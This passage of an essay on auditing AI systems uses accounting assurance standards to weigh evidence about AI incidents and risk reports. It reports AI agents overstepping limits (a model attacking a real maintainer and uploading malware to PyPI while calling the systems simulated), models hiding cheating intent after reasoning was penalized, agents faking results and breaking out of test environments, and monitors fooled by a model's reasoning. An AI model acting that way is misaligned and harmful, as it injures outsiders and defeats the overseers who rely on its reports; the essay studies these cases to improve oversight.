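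If the agent attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute:

1. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had the model summarize its work so far, as agents routinely do when a transcript gets too long.
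2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI model inventing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

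After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a simple lack of information caused the attack. The 25 runs are less informative about how often Mythos 5 would start an attack. In the original test, it took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, while every resumed run began with an attack already under way. Anthropic found in a similar incident that this makes a difference. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 percent of the time when the last thing it read was an inserted reminder to stay within the stated scope, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

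To see whether the behavior was limited to one transcript, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios with different targets. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may have behaved better because of better training or because they recognized the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. The simulations can't settle the question, because the models would behave well in a simulation either way.

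### Reading a model's reasoning and asking it why

The quickest way to find out why a model did something is to read the reasoning it wrote at the time. How far an auditor can trust that reasoning depends partly on how the developer trained the model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. The researchers therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on models' reasoning.

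An auditor should ask for the training records before relying on a model's reasoning, as a financial auditor checks a company's controls before relying on its internal reports. If a developer penalized certain statements when training the model, their absence from its later reasoning is poor evidence that it behaved well.

A model can also state a reason that the evidence doesn't support. When Anthropic disclosed its three cybersecurity incidents in July, it said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic based this on Claude's reasoning, which regularly described the systems that way. In September, after more analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

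The most worrying of the three incidents also involved Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly treated only 1 percent that way. Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but during the task it mostly explained it away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

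Such reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behavior. It found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An auditor searching millions of transcripts with a similar tool could miss a serious case for the same reason.

Investigators can also stop a transcript partway through, insert a question and see how the model responds. The response depends heavily on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 27 percent of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When researchers asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped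 or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent.

The institute's results depended on wording too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found, from any model, favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue.

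The auditing rule that inquiry alone is never enough applies at least as well here. Written reasoning has one advantage over a later answer, since the model produced it before acting, but its value as evidence also depends on its content. Mythos 5 once wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but soon decided it was probably in a simulation and carried on. The remark about the real internet is more informative than the many passages calling everything simulated, because a model trained to finish its tasks might produce those passages whether or not the evidence supported them.

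Interpretability offers a check that doesn't rely on the model's own account. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. But these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic trusts the model's reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a sensible reason to prefer them for now, but it doesn't make them any more independent of the model. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify what the models wrote, but they could not have understood the incident without it.

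### Removing a suspected cause

Editing a transcript can show which circumstances affected a model's behavior. It can't show how the model came to respond to them that way, because the answer to that lies in training. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR set out what investigators need to find such root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they should be able to:

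- run every model involved and reproduce the behavior in similar situations
- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- use AI classifiers to search the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training
- for the most thorough investigations, remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behavior changes

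METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and wants independent researchers to lead it or at least review it in depth. Its own investigation of OpenAI's agents the following month fell well short of this list because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and METR's questions did not cover training.

The last item is the most direct way to test whether training data caused a behavior, and it is affordable for a small system. The wholesaler's auditor had found 40 training conversations in which staff gave large refunds after getting approval by phone. To test whether these taught the assistant to skip approval, the company could train five copies of the model with the 40 conversations and five without, then give all ten the same 1,000 requests. It needs several copies of each because training is partly random, so a single pair could differ by chance. If the first five gave an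 average of 30 unapproved refunds and the others an average of 4, the company could conclude that the 40 conversations caused most of the problem.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. If both groups gave 30 unapproved refunds, the 40 conversations might still teach the habit, but other data could be teaching it too, in which case removing either one alone would change nothing. Developers of the largest models also can't afford to repeat all of training for every suspicion. They can repeat a late stage or experiment on a smaller model, but the results may not apply to the original model.

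Anthropic searched its models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but found no definitive root cause. Examples of biased reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that this training was not directly rewarding them. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behavior reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. This is good evidence that the exercises help, but it does not show what caused the biased reasoning.

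Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. Anthropic's finding that biased reasoning did not increase during reinforcement learning counts somewhat against this, though an earlier stage of training could have caused the bias. The institute's researchers say their evidence is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic has that information, but it has an interest in the answer. Someone with Anthropic's access and the institute's independence could test the hypothesis properly, which is a good argument for METR's list.

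### A record of the event or a new experiment?

Reconstructing a model's behavior arguably counts as audit evidence, because the standards define evidence broadly and already accept reperformance and auditors' own estimates. If an auditor can estimate a bank's future losses without an invoice, they should also be able to run an AI assistant and estimate how often it will exceed its refund limit.

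The opposing argument is that a reconstruction produces new behavior. In one incident Anthropic reported in July, an internal research model broke into other organizations' systems, then realized that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic resumed the model from points in the transcript, it continued attacking in most of the new runs, which suggests that the original outcome was lucky. An auditor with only the new runs could easily have reported that the original attack continued, while one with only the transcript would have been too confident that the model would stop next time.

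I think both arguments are right about different claims.

To check the complaint about November 12, the auditor could send the customer's message to the same model 1,000 times. If ten answers promised a refund, the assistant could have made the promise, but that wouldn't prove it did. If no answers promised one, the chance of such a promise would probably be below 0.3 percent, and her account would look doubtful, though still possible. The 1,000 answers would be much better evidence about what the assistant would tell the next customer who sent that message than about what it told her.

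| Method | What the system did | How people built and ran it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-running | Strong for whether a recorded answer came from a stated model and input; recovers a missing answer only if every condition survives | Can show that a provider ran the version it promised | Covers only the input tested |
| Resampling | Shows what could have happened | Can check a test result the company reported | Good for common behavior in familiar situations, weak for rare behavior |
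| Reasoning and questions | Good for what the model wrote, weak for why it acted | Little | Suggests what to test |
| Removing a suspected cause | Can explain a tendency, but not prove why one event happened | Can show whether certain data or a training step produced a behavior | Can show whether a remedy works in the situations tested |

The reliability of all four also depends on who does the work and how much of it they report. An investigator can choose where to resume a transcript, how to word a question and how many runs to make, and a developer could publish only the runs that favored it. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although those forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release. An auditor relying on someone else's reconstruction would want a plan fixed in advance, a list of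 every run, and enough access to repeat some of them.

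## What can an auditor conclude without a ledger?

An auditor has to match the wording of a report to the evidence, and accountants have a few standard forms for this. Suppose the wholesaler asks an accounting firm to report on its claim that in November the assistant issued no refund above $200 without approval.

| Form of report | What the firm might write | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated in all material respects | Enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely |
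| Limited assurance | Nothing came to our attention that suggests the claim is materially wrong | Less evidence, often from inquiry and analytical procedures |
| Agreed-upon procedures | We looked for approvals for 212 large refunds and found 209 | Only the records that the agreed steps require |
| Disclaimer of opinion | We could not obtain enough evidence and express no opinion | Nothing more, since the lack of evidence is the reason for it |

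A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The value of limited assurance, which can sound almost as strong, depends on whether the firm's work would have uncovered a problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten of the claims a firm checks is false and that the firm never objects to a true one. If limited work catches half of the false claims, a clean report lowers the chance that a claim is false from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If fuller work catches 95 percent of them, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent.

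In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the firm carries out steps it has agreed with the client and reports what it found, without drawing a conclusion. This suits incomplete records because the report covers only the items checked. But the client helps choose the steps, and a hurried reader may mistake a list of clean findings for an opinion.

Suppose the wholesaler lost its log and approval records for November 10 to 12. The firm could give a qualified opinion, which accepts the claim except for those three days. If so much was missing that the firm could not judge the claim as a whole, it would have to disclaim an opinion. An adverse opinion would require evidence that the claim is wrong, such as the three large refunds with no approval in the table. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, also rules out switching to limited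 assurance to get around missing records.

### Assurance where there was never a ledger

ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria and a reasonable prospect of getting the evidence, but not a ledger. Suitable criteria are benchmarks that are relevant and clear enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. Auditors already use ISAE 3000, or standards built on it, for several things that nobody records as transactions.

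An auditor can test a company's controls without a ledger. Businesses that store data with a cloud company often ask it for a service-organization control report, such as a SOC 2 report in the United States. Suppose the cloud company says it removes former employees' access within a day. The auditor gets a list of 80 leavers from the personnel department, picks 25, and checks when each person's account was closed. Because the list comes from a different department, the auditor can find accounts that the security team forgot to close. The test supports the claim that the control worked, but doesn't show that nobody broke in.

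Greenhouse-gas statements depend on measurement under agreed rules instead. A haulage firm that burned 100,000 liters of diesel multiplies that by a published factor of about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per liter and reports 270 tonnes. Nobody weighed the gas. The auditor checks the fuel invoices, the factor, and whether the firm counted all its trucks. Under ISAE 3410, the standard for these statements, the report also warns readers that the underlying science is uncertain. (A broader sustainability standard, ISSA 5000, replaces it for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.)

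A haulage firm can calculate its emissions from its financial accounts, because they already record the fuel it buys and published factors convert fuel into emissions. An AI developer can similarly use its billing records to count tokens, but no published factor converts tokens into harm.

In 2023, Germany's institute of public auditors, the IDW, issued PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems. It builds on ISAE 3000 and has criteria for law and ethics, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor can report only on whether a company's measures are suitable on a certain date, or also on whether they worked over a period. The wholesaler might state that it tests the assistant before every change, reviews a sample of conversations each month, and requires a pass rate of 98 percent on a stated test. An auditor could check all three statements. With a clean report, the wholesaler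 could say that it controls the assistant as described, but the report would not cover how the assistant responds to a wording that no customer has tried.

An auditor can therefore provide assurance without a ledger, as the treatment of accounting estimates also showed, but needs a control to test or a measure to apply. Developers often have no settled version of either for the claims people care about most.

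### Narrowing the claim

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an outside auditor decides whether the evidence shows that an algorithm meets each of a set of specific criteria, rather than whether it is trustworthy. The paper's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of software that employers use to screen job applicants.

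The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30 and 24 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.8. An auditor can calculate this from a list of applicants. The city's rules require the audit to state how many applicants it left out because the employer didn't know their sex or race.

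The narrow claim is easier to support because it covers less. The law sets no passing ratio, and the calculations it requires cover sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so software could score well and still reject deaf applicants unfairly. The wholesaler could claim only that its payment system rejected every large refund that lacked an approval number. An auditor could verify that completely, and it is arguably the claim that matters for refunds. Nobody has found an equally good narrow claim for a model that might sabotage its developer.

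### Auditing the company and stating how closely

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development, now heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes auditing the whole organization, including its security, computing and governance, because a review of a single model can miss risks that arise elsewhere in the company. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information and would state which of four AI Assurance Levels applies.

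The lowest level, AAL-1, is close to the best of current practice. The auditor works for a limited period and places considerable trust in what the company provides. The highest, AAL-4, should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, a standard an international treaty might require. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general starting point and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think the top two levels need more research.

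AVERI's levels describe how thoroughly the auditor looked and how much deception the audit could withstand, while the accountants' terms, reasonable and limited assurance, describe how confident the auditor is in a conclusion. A reader needs both, because an auditor could be very confident in a modest claim after a shallow audit and still be unsure about a hard question after a deep one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early assessment of companies rather than single models. It assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Fixing the dates in advance gave the assessment something like an accounting period. But a company can follow good procedures and still produce a model with a flaw that nobody finds, so auditing the company does not fully establish whether its model is flawed.

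### Surveying known misbehavior, then looking for more

Both proposals begin with something to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that verification is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

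Shareholders read a financial auditor's short opinion but never see the files behind it. That can work because auditors apply common standards, and regulators can inspect the files and punish bad work, as they did with EY after Wirecard. AI evaluators have no such standards yet, so readers have less reason to trust their opinions without the supporting evidence.

In October 2026, METR proposed a way to tell the public more about the risk of losing control of the most advanced AI. An investigator would survey a company's internal record of AI misbehavior, then test whether that record understates the risk. In the second step, the investigator goes beyond listing incidents and looks for misbehavior that the company's own monitoring missed, much as an auditor searches for unrecorded debts.

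By the time of the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. That number is a minimum, and growth in the count could reflect worse behavior or better searching.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for unauthorized access shows how hard it is to rule out understatement. Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search. Outsiders could test the search harder by hiding realistic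 incidents in the transcripts, without telling the searchers what kind, and counting how many it finds.

Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of misbehavior the outsiders had thought to hide. But it would give "we found nothing else" a known error rate, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

### What METR could say about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. According to these claims, the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all of their behavior. If misalignment does exist, safeguards such as monitoring, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and reviews of code changes will probably prevent a catastrophe.

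Code reviews and monitoring are controls, so an auditor could test them much as in a SOC 2 engagement. No control test can settle the claims about hidden abilities and unknown misalignment, because they concern what the models would do. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

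Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had included only in the internal version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

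An auditor can consistently judge that a model is unlikely to have done some harm, because it lacks the ability, and still doubt its character and supervision. Similarly, a new clerk who doesn't have the password to the company's bank account probably hasn't emptied it, even if the clerk is dishonest and poorly supervised. This reasoning no longer applies once the clerk gets the password. AI models are quickly becoming more capable, so auditors need to recheck any argument from limited ability with each new model.

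In assurance terms, the review disclaims an opinion on whether the models were misaligned, because the evidence could not settle that question. On whether the risk was low, it falls short of limited assurance. An auditor giving limited assurance reports that "nothing came to our attention", which is useful only if a problem probably would have come to their attention. The reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they had also learned of things that counted against the company's case.

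A disclaimer doesn't fit the reviewers' view of the overall risk either, because an auditor who disclaims gives no opinion and the reviewers gave one. A scientist can sensibly write "Probably true, but this report doesn't show it", but accountants have no standard form for that conclusion. An auditor in that position would normally have to gather more evidence or decline to conclude.

An auditor of a greenhouse-gas statement can measure an error in tonnes and decide that 5 tonnes in 270 doesn't matter. Nobody has agreed how to measure the probability of catastrophe or what probability counts as low, so two reviewers could accept the same facts and disagree about whether Anthropic's statement was correct.

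METR had previously judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey was too small and crudely worded to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

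Similarly, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. This resembles checking an accounting estimate against what happened after year-end. A record of public use is fair evidence about common failures, but an auditor can't use it for a model the public has never had access to.

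### More access for the reviewer, less for the reader

The October reviewers had less access than METR has since obtained. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports Anthropic's October 15 announcement that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

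The first results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, a more useful finding that an endorsement of the overall conclusion alone would have left out.

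METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

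Much like shareholders, readers of this assessment have to trust the auditor's judgment. But they have no regulator who can inspect the auditor's files, and they know experts could have read the evidence differently. The table at least shows where they are relying on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't deserve to be trusted as an auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also objects that METR's staff is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

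The point about authority is the strongest, because an auditor whom the client can dismiss at any time has little protection when it finds something serious. The social ties are also a real conflict of interest. METR has nonetheless called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in six months and suggested that the company missed its own warning threshold, which is some evidence that METR's judgment is honest. But a reviewer with no ties might still have pushed harder for the redacted material.

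### What the new rules ask of auditors

Auditors of AI companies may soon have a firmer legal position in Illinois, which passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. A legal duty to be audited makes it harder for a developer to dismiss its auditor without hiring another.

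The federal government is moving sooner, through voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might apply, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

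Neither measure appears to specify which records a developer must keep for its auditor. The accord's standards could still do so, and rules on logging would fit naturally into standards for internal controls. Europe's AI Act will at least set a minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems.

Without such a rule, most of the evidence may be gone by the time an auditor arrives. A developer that deletes its transcripts after 30 days would have only about one month of them left for an audit covering a year. The auditor could still test the developer's controls, run the current model and read the incident reports, but might have to disclaim an opinion on what the model did during the other eleven months.
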